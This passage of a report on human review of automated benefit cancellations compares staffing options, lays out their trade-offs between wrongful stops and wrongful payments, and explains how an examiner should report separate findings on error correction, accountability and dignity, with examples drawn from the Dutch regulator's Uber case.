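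Preventing 12 wrongful stops may still justify 14 more wrongful payments, but each stop prevented would take about 15 hours of work. The engineers could probably prevent more wrongful stops for the same money. The better argument for the extra staff is that everyone would get individual attention and somebody could give the reasons for every cancellation.

#### Fewer automated decisions

The agency could instead have the model recommend only as many cancellations as A can read in full. It would make sense to keep the recommendations most likely to be right, which is the opposite of how A chose her files. Suppose the model recommends only 450 of the 550 least risky cancellations, and these include 16 of the 20 wrong ones. If A works as accurately as before, only about 6 people wrongly lose their benefits, and nobody loses them unless A has read their file in full.

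However, 466 people who are no longer entitled to benefits never come to A's attention, and she wrongly lets another 12 keep theirs, so the agency makes 478 wrongful payments. Compared with reading the riskiest files, this reduces overall harm only if a wrongful stop is more than about ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. The director would also have to answer for the money, and some of the people who received it might later be told to repay it.

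#### Separate people for separate aims

A could read the 450 riskiest files while a second employee read what each of the other 550 claimants had written and answered it. At six minutes per claimant, the second employee would need 55 hours a month, less than a third of the extra time needed to read every file in full. She would probably also notice some of the 20 remaining errors.

She must be able to stop a cancellation, or at least delay it until A has read the file. Otherwise, like the caseworker who telephones every claimant, she couldn't change anything. Each file she passed on would also take 20 minutes of A's time. If dignity requires the person who listens to make the decision her own, she would have to confirm or reject the cancellation herself, not just send notes to A.

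Dividing the work makes accountability harder, because A might assume that her colleague has checked a claimant's explanation while the colleague assumes that A has checked the figures. The agency should record which of them is responsible for each file and name that person in the letter to the claimant.

#### A hearing on request

The agency could write to the 550 people before stopping their payments and offer each of them a conversation with someone who can prevent the cancellation. If one in five accepted and each conversation took 15 minutes, including time to write a note, the 110 conversations would take 27.5 hours. If 6 of the 20 people whom the model got wrong were among those who accepted, and all 6 kept their benefits, wrongful stops would fall from 52 to 46.

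This spares people who would rather not discuss their lives with an official. But those who most need a hearing may be least likely to ask for one, because they are in hospital, can't read the letter or don't believe a hearing will help. PPC Land reports research by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. A clear letter and a telephone call to those who don't reply would help, although the calls would use up some of the time saved.

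The table compares the choices. Its figures depend on the assumptions above, and the row for separate people doesn't include any errors the second employee finds.

| Choice | Hours a month | Wrongful stops | Wrongful payments | Attention before a stop | Who can explain a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spends nine minutes on every file | 150 | 80 | 30 | Brief, for everyone | A, in simple cases |
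| A reads the riskiest 450 | 150 | 52 | 10 | None for 550 people | A, but only for files she read |
| More staff read every file | 333 | 40 | 24 | Full, for everyone | The reviewer who read the file |
| Fewer automated decisions | 150 | 6 | 478 | Full, for everyone who loses money | A |
| Separate people | 205, plus referrals | 52 | 10 | Full for 450, shorter for 550 | A or her colleague, if their duties are clear |
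| Hearing on request | About 178 | 46 | 10 | Full for 450; for the rest, only if they ask | A, or whoever held the hearing |

If the agency can pay for 55 more hours, using separate people is probably the best choice, because everyone gets some attention and A's work on the riskiest files is unaffected. If it can't pay for more hours, it could take the 27.5 hours for hearings out of A's reading time. She would then read about 82 fewer of the 450 files, and the agency could leave out the least risky ones.

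An examiner can calculate the hours and overpayments that a hearing involves, but the people who answer to the public should decide how many are acceptable, just as they should decide how to weigh wrongful stops against wrongful payments. If they decide only after the test, the agency could choose whichever aim its reviewer happened to serve best.

### Writing a finding that names the aim

A report that concludes only that the agency's oversight is "meaningful" would hide the choice it made. The finding should identify the decision under examination, the aim, the standard the agency had to meet and the evidence. Suppose that before the test, the agency set a limit of 70 errors a month and promised every claimant a reason and a hearing. It then had A read the riskiest 450 files. The examiner could write:

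The process passed the error correction test because an expert's recheck put errors at about 62 a month, below the agency's limit of 70 and the 100 expected without review. Of these errors, 52 were wrongful stops. The process failed the accountability test because, for 550 of the 942 payments the agency stopped, no employee could give reasons based on the claimant's file. The director could explain why the reviewer had not read those files. The process also failed the dignity test because the same 550 people lost their benefits without anyone considering their circumstances or what they had written.

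The examiner should not combine these into one score, because most of the 550 people nobody heard gained nothing from the fall in errors.

The examiner also needs a third result, "not shown", besides "passed" and "failed", because evidence is often missing. In Uber's case, error correction was "not shown" because neither BDK Advokati nor WageIndicator reports any comparison of the risk team's decisions with the right answers. Calling that a failure would imply that someone had found the team incompetent. But the organisation shouldn't pass either, since it controls the files and could run the test. The examiner should state what evidence would settle the question and set a deadline for the organisation to produce it.

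If a process has several stages, each stage needs its own finding. An accurate and courteous interview before Uber permanently closes an account would not help a driver who has already spent two weeks suspended with no human review. The legal result belongs in a separate sentence, because a court may find that a human really intervened, as it did for the interviewed driver, without deciding whether that human could recognise an error.

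Reporting a separate finding for each aim also limits what an organisation can claim. The agency in the example could tell the public that human review reduces its errors, but not that a person considers every case.

Using the tests together also makes the remedy clearer. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said when announcing the Uber fine that a human should have looked at the decisions first. Uber could follow that advice by adding a third employee in Kraków who looks at the same screen as the other two. But if the finding is that drivers had no hearing, somebody has to contact them before the decision.
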